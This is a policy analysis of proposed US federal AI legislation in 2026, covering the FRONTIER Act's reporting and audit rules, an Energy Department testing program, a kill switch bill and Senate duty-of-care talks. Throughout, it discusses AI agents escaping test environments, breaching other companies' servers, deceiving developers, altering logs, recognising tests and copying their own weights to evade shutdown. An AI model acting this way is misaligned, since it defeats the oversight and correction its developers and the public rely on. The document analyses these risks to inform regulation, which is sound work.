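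Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with such powers. He expects critics to object that either the industry or the White House would control it. He replies that the existing system is worse, because one company's unverified claim was enough to shut down another company's product. He is right about June, but a president who appoints the new agency's leaders could pressure them too. The stronger argument for a statute is that it could require the agency to show the company its evidence and allow a prompt appeal, so a judge would have something specific to review.

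Anthropic complained that the June letter "did not provide specific details" of the national security concern. The risk that other people would use a working jailbreak is a good reason not to publish it, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick would withhold the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the problem.

Executive policy is also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the next president could do the same to the June 2 order, the task force and Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws. FTC settlements can last longer, often 20 years, but they bind only the companies that sign them. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down, although a president who dislikes it can still enforce it halfheartedly.

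Thune worried that letting the Commerce Department write AI rules would give the executive branch too much power. The June shutdown suggests that leaving the law unchanged carries a similar risk, because the department cut users off from two models with a letter, despite having no special authority over AI. A Republican who dislikes unchecked executive power might reasonably prefer a statute that says when an official can do this and how a company can challenge the decision.

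Even a strong president can't act on a problem without knowing about it. In June, the government learned about the alleged weakness in Anthropic's models because a rival's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. Rivals might not know about the next problem, and no federal law required the company responsible to report it.

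## Drafting rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports

The mildest AI bills would require developers to report serious incidents, publish safety plans and let outside auditors check those plans. The incident reports would make the government less dependent on tips from rival companies. Developers would still mostly decide what to build and release.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, was the most developed of these bills. Two newer proposals came out on November 19, but only as summaries, and a company's duties depend on the exact definitions and deadlines in a bill's text.

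| Proposal | Date | What its sponsors published |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | June 4 | Full text of a discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | July 23 | Full text of an introduced bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | November 19 | Section-by-section summary |
| SAFE AI Act | November 19 | Outline |

### From the June draft to the July bill

The 269-page Great American AI Act covered much more than frontier models, including workforce development, free speech and international cooperation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier rules as the most important part for many developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that these rules were meant to turn the leading state laws on transparency,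 auditing and whistleblowers into national standards.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and then introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill. They had narrowed the draft's preemption of state law and reworked its auditing and reporting rules, according to a congressional announcement carried by Capitol Releases. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that they also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

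The bill leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections. An engineer who thought her employer was hiding an incident could still report it confidentially, because the bill opens its reporting channel to the public. But the bill would not stop the company from firing her if it found out.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had argued in July that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its preemption of state laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). He called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws.

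Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, he was pushing for a committee markup in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

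Subramanyam wanted that language because of the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's text has a print date of July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters had probably settled their definitions before they knew about it.

### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. The bill adds duties in two steps, based on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

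| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; get a yearly audit; report on internal risks; register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

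The June draft had used revenue alone. Spending is a better guide to danger, because a company can train a powerful model long before it has many customers. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large, so a laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety plan, however capable its models became.

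The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if training costs keep climbing and harmless models start to exceed them. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If a dangerous model one day needed only a tenth of the computing power specified in the bill, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

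### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The bill keeps the June draft's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage). The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- It gives someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
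- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. If an AI agent's attack cost a bank $200 million in repairs and stolen funds, and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count as property damage.

The bill uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report. These include unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves and that a thief would need to run a copy. They also include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

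The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, which could cause years of argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticizes an OpenAI policy blueprint, noted that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control. It also pointed out that, four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. The bill uses the same terms as the blueprint, so it is open to the same criticism.

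### Safety plans and model reports

The bill would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the model's weights and how it responds to incidents. It would also have to cover the decision to use a model inside the company, which is where OpenAI's and Anthropic's problems began.

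The company must then follow its plan. This is a bigger change than requiring publication, because a company that ignores a voluntary plan mostly risks embarrassment. A company that significantly changes its plan has 30 days to publish its reasons. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days of enactment.

All frontier developers, including the smallest, would have to publish a report, often called a model card, on each new model by the time it is released. The report would list basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment done under the company's plan. The smallest developers would not need a plan, so their reports could contain little about catastrophic risk.

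A developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and send the Commerce Department the full version.

### Audits and evaluations

Auditors check each year whether a large developer followed its own plan. This is useful but limited. If a company commits in its plan only to "consider" pausing a risky model, it can comply by considering a pause briefly and then carrying on.

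Very large developers would need an independent verification organization to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The organization would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it is responding to any recommended changes. Seven days after that, the organization would have to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

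The bill sets a strange standard for "enough". A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it causes a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of a disaster on that scale for any commercial product, and the estimates of both benefits and risk would be very rough. If the standard only capped the risk, the evaluator would at least not have to forecast a company's sales to estimate the benefits.

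The duty to hire an evaluator would also start late. It would take effect a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first evaluator with room for a client, so it would never begin if no organization qualified. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it took all 180 days and licensed an evaluator the next day, the duty would begin about a year and a half after enactment.

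### The office in charge and its penalties

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license evaluators and receive incident reports. The secretary of commerce would appoint this official. If the bill had passed in 2026, Howard Lutnick, the secretary who sent the June letter to Anthropic, would have made the appointment.

The bill gives the official a lot of work but hardly describes the office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, objects that no section establishes the office, whereas the June draft had authorized $100 million a year. The draft would also have given a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Under the July text, large developers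 pay fees that cover the cost of registering them, which is a small part of the office's work. An office without experts could receive reports that nobody on its staff understood.

A developer that broke the disclosure or reporting rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The US attorney general could sue to collect the money and ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could do the same.

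### A hypothetical escape

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers at a very large developer read the logs of a weekend hacking test and discover that an unreleased model left its test environment, reached the internet, entered the servers of three outside companies and copied some files. Nobody was hurt, and the engineers shut the model down within minutes of reading the logs.

With no new law, the company would have no federal duty to tell the government that its model had escaped. Under the July bill, once its duties had taken effect, the main deadlines would be these:

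| What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developer alerts law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Developer reports to the Commerce Department, if this is a critical safety incident | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| Evaluator sends a new report, if it decides that its earlier approval no longer holds | 7 days after that decision |
| Developer tells the evaluator what it will do | 7 days after getting the new report |
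| Developer sends Commerce its response and the evaluator's opinion of it | 21 days after getting the new report |

The Tuesday deadline would probably not apply, unless one of the servers ran something like hospital equipment. The Thursday deadline depends on whether this was a critical safety incident. The damage was far below $1 billion, and the model did not copy its own weights to another computer, so the remaining grounds are loss of control and deception.

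The company's lawyers could argue that the company never lost control, because the model stopped as soon as someone told it to. The better reading is that nobody controlled the model over the weekend, when it was inside other companies' servers without its operators' knowledge. But the bill's wording does not settle the point, so a company could use this argument to justify keeping quiet. If the model had also altered its logs to hide what it did, the deception clause might apply.

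The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to have a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This is fair to an honest company that needs time to investigate, but it does not speed up detection. OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and the company disclosed it the next day, so the bill would have changed nothing if the 72 hours had begun on July 20. If they had begun on July 5, when OpenAI's leaders handled a related security incident, a report would have been due on July 8, eight days before Hugging Face announced the attack. A company would have good reason to argue that the period began on the later date.

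The bill does not require the developer to tell the three companies whose servers the model entered. Other laws might, depending on what was in the files. Victims may not notice an intrusion, as happened in Anthropic's incidents. Adding a sentence requiring developers to notify victims promptly would fix this with little added burden.

The public might not learn much either. The Commerce Department would keep the incident report confidential and give Congress only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting by January 1, 2028. No model report would be due until the company released the model. Even then, the report would not have to mention the escape explicitly, although it might have to include the company's response, because the bill requires it to list other steps taken under the safety plan.

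The June draft would have given the developer 15 days instead of three. The extra time might produce a more accurate report on an incident that is already over, but 15 days is far too long for one that is still going on, as OpenAI's was in early July.

### The November proposals

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her updated bill on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions concern independent evaluators, orders to correct problems, a Commerce Department office and near-miss reporting.

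A duty to report near misses would matter most in a case where a firewall had stopped the model before it reached anyone else's servers. Under the July text, the company could fairly say that its controls had worked, and it might not have to report anything. The duty should cover that escape, and it would make the argument over loss of control less important. Near misses are also much more common than disasters, so officials could learn from them before a model did serious damage.

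If the reporting duty covered all the tens of thousands of incidents that Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had mentioned, the office could receive so many trivial reports that it would easily miss an important one. The text will need to specify which close calls are serious enough to report.

Giving an official the power to order corrections would fill another gap. Under the July bill, an evaluator can recommend a change and publicly criticize a company that refuses it, but the company has no clear duty to make the change. Commerce might be able to impose that duty by regulation. If the hypothetical developer promised better monitoring and then did little, the official could act without waiting for a new rule or an emergency.

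An office in the Commerce Department answers the complaint that the July bill barely created one, provided that Congress also pays for the staff.

The SAFE AI Act was at an even earlier stage. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, outlined the legislation. Lawyers for the hypothetical developer would need to know exactly how the bill defines an incident and when the reporting clock starts before they could say what the company had to do by Thursday. They would have the same difficulty with Trahan's summary.

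### Whether disclosure would stop a dangerous model

Disclosure rules alone do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not do enough to keep Americans safe, Roll Call reported. Subramanyam conceded that the July bill was "only the first step".

The bill's supporters can answer that it does more than inform people, because a company's published promises can restrain it directly. Suppose a company's plan says that it will not internally use a model that can switch off its own monitoring. If an auditor finds that the company used such a model anyway, the attorney general can ask a court to order the company to stop.

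Each company writes its own plan, so a cautious company with a strict plan could face penalties for conduct that is legal for a careless rival with a vague one. This gives every company a reason to promise less than it intends to do. Commerce's minimum requirements could prevent the worst of this if they are demanding enough.

Disclosure can also help people outside the company protect themselves, but only if they hear about the danger. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, said an incident like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet the bill requires Commerce to restrict incident reports to staff who need to know. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit a weakness. Once the developer has fixed it, there is a good case for publishing an account that names the company, as air crash investigators do.

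The objection is therefore largely right about the disclosure rules alone. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, but they might have forced the company to take the warning signs in May more seriously if its own plan had required someone to follow them up. The July bill also includes an emergency power to suspend a model, which suggests that Obernolte and Trahan did not think disclosure was enough.

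### Auditors who depend on their clients

The developer would choose and pay both its auditor and its evaluator. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it, and that reason is stronger when there are few possible clients. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another of the bill's sponsors, described its targets as a "handful of companies." Losing one client would be much harder for an AI evaluator with five possible clients than for an accounting firm with hundreds.

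The bill tries to prevent this in several ways. An auditor and its client cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the client cannot make payment depend on the result. To get a license, evaluators must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose it if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. The evaluator sends its report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the official copy first. The company must also give the evaluator unredacted records, and officials can review redactions in the published report that they think go too far.

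One provision, however, would make evaluators immune from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations might take the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But this much protection removes one of the main reasons for evaluators to be careful.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do this work first, because an independent private market does not yet exist. Government-approved private firms could gradually take over as they became ready. This would solve the problem of payment, but the government would have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well, and a president friendly to the industry could tell them to be lenient. Still, it seems the better way to start, because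 even a small team of government evaluators could begin without waiting for a private market or the first license.

### Costs for smaller companies

Large companies can hire compliance staff more easily than small ones, so regulation often helps the companies it was meant to restrain. Franklin responds that the bill ties its heavier duties to spending on AI, which leaves small companies free to build products "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

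He is right about most startups. A company that builds an app on someone else's model has not trained a frontier model, so it has no obligations under these rules. No company would need an audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

The bill does not make clear whether a startup counts as a frontier developer if it downloads a very large open-weight model and adjusts it, for example to answer medical questions. It might, because the bill counts the computing power used in a model's original training along with that used for any later changes. But the definition of a developer can also be read to exclude the startup, because it did not do the original training. A clear exemption for small adjustments would settle this.

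The maximum penalty is also the same for every company. A million dollars a day could close a startup within weeks, while a company that spends $10 billion on AI might treat it as a minor expense. A judge could impose less on the startup but could not exceed the maximum for the larger company. Tying the limit to revenue would be easier on small companies and give the largest ones a stronger reason to report on time.

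## Drafting powers to test, block or shut down a model

Three bipartisan proposals would have given the government more control over frontier models than disclosure rules do. Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block releases, a Senate bill would have required developers to hand over their models for testing, and a House bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

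The two bills with public text predated the summer's alarm. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Senate bill in September 2025. The House bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has a print date of July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. The timing may explain why neither bill fits that incident very well.

### The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz negotiations

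John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz do not appear to have published the text of their bill or introduced it by early December. Most of what is known about its contents comes from Reuters, whose sources included Senate aides and a lobbyist. Such sources sometimes describe a provision to reporters to build support for it or to stir up opposition, so each reported feature is best read as something the negotiators were discussing in mid-September.

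In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported on September 11 that the bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. If a customer slips on a restaurant's wet floor, for example, a court asks whether the owner took the precautions a careful owner would have taken, such as putting out a sign. Under the bill, AI companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

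The senators were considering letting the government question AI developers before anyone got hurt, whereas a duty of care normally matters after an injury, when the victim sues. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), published on September 14, cites an aide and a lobbyist who described a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

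The September 11 report also described a power that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company would be able to challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

An important detail is whether the government or the company has to go to court. If the government needed a judge's approval to block a model, it would have to produce its evidence first. If it could block the model by itself, the company would have to sue while its product stayed off the market. Even a company that won after six months might find that a competitor had overtaken it. Cruz said he preferred "independent judges", which suggests that he wanted courts to have a large role, but he could have meant either arrangement.

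These powers are hard to reconcile with the "light touch" Thune promised the same week, and with accounts that testing before release was optional under his bill. The negotiators may have been discussing several versions. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

The senators' statements also did not make clear whether the bill would cover loss of control. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, whose support could bring in other Democrats, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. These dangers come mostly from people misusing a model. Congress could respond to the summer's incidents by passing a bill limited to these dangers, which would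 not cover a model that acts against its developer.

The talks quickly lost momentum. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely way for Congress to act that year. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

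*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not part of the talks in mid-September. On October 7 she released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her principles may have clarified what Democrats wanted, but they also gave Cruz another document to negotiate over.

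### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is more definite. It would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a program that tests advanced AI systems for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. Every developer of such a system would have to take part, even one that has only taken steps to begin a training run. A developer therefore could not avoid the program by keeping its model in-house.

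On request, a developer would have to give the energy secretary materials that the program needs. These could include:

- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- the model's weights
- details of its training and design

These materials are nearly everything a competitor or a foreign spy would want. The bill provides for classified tests but doesn't specify how the department must protect the materials. Department staff could test a model properly without keeping their own copy of its weights, for example by working on the developer's computers. Congress could limit the risk of theft by requiring this approach where possible.

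Under the bill, a developer that refused to cooperate could not release its system and would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day, whether or not it released the system. The bill sets no maximum fine, and the minimum would apply even to a young company that sent its records late.

The department's testers would try to break a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks they found. But the bill does not require the model to pass, so a company could hand over everything, receive a report that its model deceived the testers and tried to escape, and legally release the model the next day.

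Congress would need to pass another law to change that. The bill's stated purpose is to give lawmakers evidence. The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, and would update the recommendation every year until the program ended after seven years. This is a sensible way to write rules for a technology that nobody understands well, but it would be too slow for a danger that might arrive in 2027.

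Hawley understated the bill when he called it "a little more process". Making companies surrender their weights goes far beyond informal testing. The program would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, including "potential nationalization", a government takeover of the companies or their systems. That clause would not itself nationalize anything, but it could easily put off Republicans who wanted light regulation.

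In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal argued that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to wreak havoc on the country's cyber infrastructure, Solender reported. The summer's incidents showed that agents could break into real companies, but they caused too little damage to prove the senators' larger claim. However, a testing program is partly meant to find out how much damage such agents could do.

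The letter did not get them a vote. Their bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee a year earlier, and the committee's chairman, Cruz, was negotiating a different bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that there was no timetable for a vote.

### The Lieu–Moran kill switch bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Moran said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", but that humans needed to remain able to control it.

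The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers them only if a company offers the technology to others, for example through an app or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

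The bill does not make clear whether its revenue test applies to each model separately or to a company's earnings from all its large models. Under the first reading, a model released in January would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it until the following January at the earliest, and by then its developer might have replaced it. Under the second, the bill would cover new models immediately. The sponsors presumably meant the second, and Congress could clarify this in one sentence.

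A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the model from running.
2. Cut off users' access.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend computer networks, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. It would have to consider milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. But the agency would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply with the binding rules three months before those standards came out.

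The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
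- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario".

The damage threshold is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion, and three of the four kinds require no damage. The secretary could therefore act on an early warning sign, but only if something had already happened, so a frightening test result would not be enough. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives a different impression, describing a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

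Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill defines loss of control. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarized the definition as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's text is broader, because a system need only pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the risky situations are listed only as examples. Suppose a store's AI assistant learns that good ratings are rewarded and starts nagging customers for five-star reviews. Read literally, the definition could include this, since nobody intended the assistant to pursue that goal.

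The secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and that should protect the store. It would be better to narrow the definition as well, perhaps to cases where the system gets around a restriction or resists correction.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would check its compliance with an audit or inspection and report to Congress. The bill would not make the company delete anything, which is wise, because investigators would need the evidence and the order might turn out to be a mistake.

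The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted to pass it during the lame-duck session. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will join the leadership that sets the House's agenda in January, but Republicans control the calendar until then. In the Senate, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy had planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on September 16.

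### The proposals compared

| | Senate negotiations (as Reuters reported in September) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Lieu–Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned release that officials judge unsafe; the commerce secretary could also ask for proof of precautions | Developing an advanced AI system | A covered incident outside structured testing |
| Deciding body | Commerce secretary for proof and audits; undecided for blocking | Energy Department runs the tests; nobody decides whether a model passes | Homeland security secretary, through CISA |
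| Standard of proof | "Reasonable" steps, with no reported definition | Whether the developer cooperated | The secretary "determines" that an incident occurred; no set level of evidence |
| Appeal | Federal court | No special procedure | Request to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalty | Not reported | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

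A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could lose less money by paying the $20 million penalty than by obeying. But the bill also lets the secretary ask the attorney general to seek a court order, and executives who defy a judge can be jailed.

### The hypothetical escape under each proposal

Suppose again that an unreleased model escapes from a weekend hacking test into three companies' servers, and that its developer finds out and shuts it down on Monday morning.

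Under the Senate proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that the company had taken reasonable precautions and send auditors to test the model. If the model still seemed unsafe, the government might block its release. But the secretary would first have to learn about the escape, and Reuters did not describe a deadline for reporting escapes. If the final bill covered only biological and nuclear threats, the company could argue that the law did not apply because its model had only been hacking.

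The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have its greatest effect before the weekend. Energy Department testers might already have seen the model try to escape, and could have warned the company in their report to watch it more closely. Afterward, the company would have no specific duty to tell anyone about the escape. The department could request the records if it heard about the escape, but could not make the company keep the model off the market.

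The Lieu–Moran bill might not apply to a model that escapes during testing, even though most people would want a kill switch in that case. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and that the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. In a similar case, the developer's lawyers would argue that the exclusion applies.

The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial test, as taking place in a "controlled environment", which three strangers' servers are not. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress should exclude only what happens inside the test environment. Companies could then keep provoking bad behavior in the laboratory without reporting each instance, but they would have to report an escape.

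Whether the bill covers unreleased models is also debatable. A company must offer systems to others to count as a covered company, but the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of its training. A company that qualified because of an older product might therefore have duties for its unreleased models too. Broadband Breakfast, however, took the bill to cover only systems that a company offers to others.

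If the bill did apply, the company would have 15 days to report the escape, which is a long time to wait for such news. The model would already be off by then, so a shutdown order would do little beyond making the company preserve the weights and records. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would help more in this case than the power to order a shutdown.

### Whether a shutdown would work

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the kill switch bill because no law guaranteed that companies could shut down a system that escaped human control. TechTarget noted that developers might find a kill switch hard to implement.

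Turning off a model for everyone is fairly simple when it runs on the company's own servers, as Anthropic showed in June. The bill's harder requirement is to suspend only the users or patterns of use that pose a risk. A company that could do this reliably could stop one dangerous customer without cutting off a hospital.

The bill requires companies to have a shutdown switch, but not the monitoring they would need to know when to use it. In July, OpenAI needed better monitoring more than a better switch.

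A kill switch also cannot stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computers. If the hypothetical model had sent its weights to a rented server, the copy would keep running even if the developer turned off every machine it owned. The bill counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as loss of control, which could let the secretary act before the model sends a copy elsewhere. But with a 15-day reporting deadline, the secretary would probably be too late.

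The largest models need racks of specialized chips, so a stolen copy would most likely run in a data center, whose owner could unplug it. But the secretary could order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, and a data center owner that rented out machines would probably not be one. The power would be far more useful if the secretary could order cloud companies to cut off a runaway copy.

Open-weight models are harder to shut down, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. The bill mostly avoids this problem by covering companies that offer AI through an interface or hosted service. A company that earned $500 million from hosting an open-weight model might have to be able to turn off its own version, but other people's copies would keep running.

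The bill tells CISA to consider how developers make weights available when it updates its definitions each year. If the agency used that instruction to apply the shutdown requirement to open-weight developers, they could not comply, so the rule would amount to a ban on openly releasing the largest models. There are arguments for such a ban, but Congress should vote on it directly rather than leave it to an agency's annual update of two definitions.

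For open-weight models, the government's best chance to act is before release, because a release can't be undone. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment, so developers would have to join the testing program first, but they could still release the model after a bad result. Only the reported Senate power could stop them, so open weights are probably the strongest case for that power.

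Blocking an American release would protect the public less if a similar Chinese model were already available to download. It would also deprive researchers and small businesses of a model they could run and study themselves. A fair test would therefore measure how much danger the new model adds beyond that of models people can already get.

### What counts as reasonable

Judges often decide what is reasonable partly by looking at what careful people in the same business do. This works well for restaurants because there are thousands of them and hazards like wet floors are well known. It is harder to apply to frontier models because only a handful of companies build them, and none knows how to guarantee that a model will stay under control. The Institute for Security and Technology also noted that there is no agreed test for loss of control.

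A duty of care could still deal with avoidable mistakes, such as the internet connection left on in Anthropic's tests or the warning signs OpenAI missed in May. A court could decide, without a theory of superintelligence, whether a careful company would have checked the connection or followed up on the warning signs.

Suppose instead that a company runs every known test and watches its model closely, but the model recognizes the tests, behaves well during them and later escapes. Because the company was careful, it has probably met its duty, and the victims might get nothing. Congress could make the company pay anyway by imposing strict liability, which makes people responsible for harm from certain dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, however careful they were. Reuters did not report that the senators were considering this.

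The same uncertainty affects the power to block a release, because an official without a reliable test has to rely heavily on judgment to call a model "unsafe". Cantwell's proposed tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks would be easier to defend in court, because testers can set a model a specific task and see whether it succeeds. Officials would learn much less from these tests about whether the model deceives its developer.

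Congress could reduce the uncertainty by starting with a short list of required precautions. The list could require developers to run hacking tests without internet access, review the logs every day and give a named person authority to stop a run. It would soon need updating, which is a reason to let an agency maintain it, but Thune's reluctance to let the Commerce Department write rules would make that difficult. If no agency defined "reasonable", judges would define it case by case, mostly after something had gone wrong.

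### The risk of political misuse

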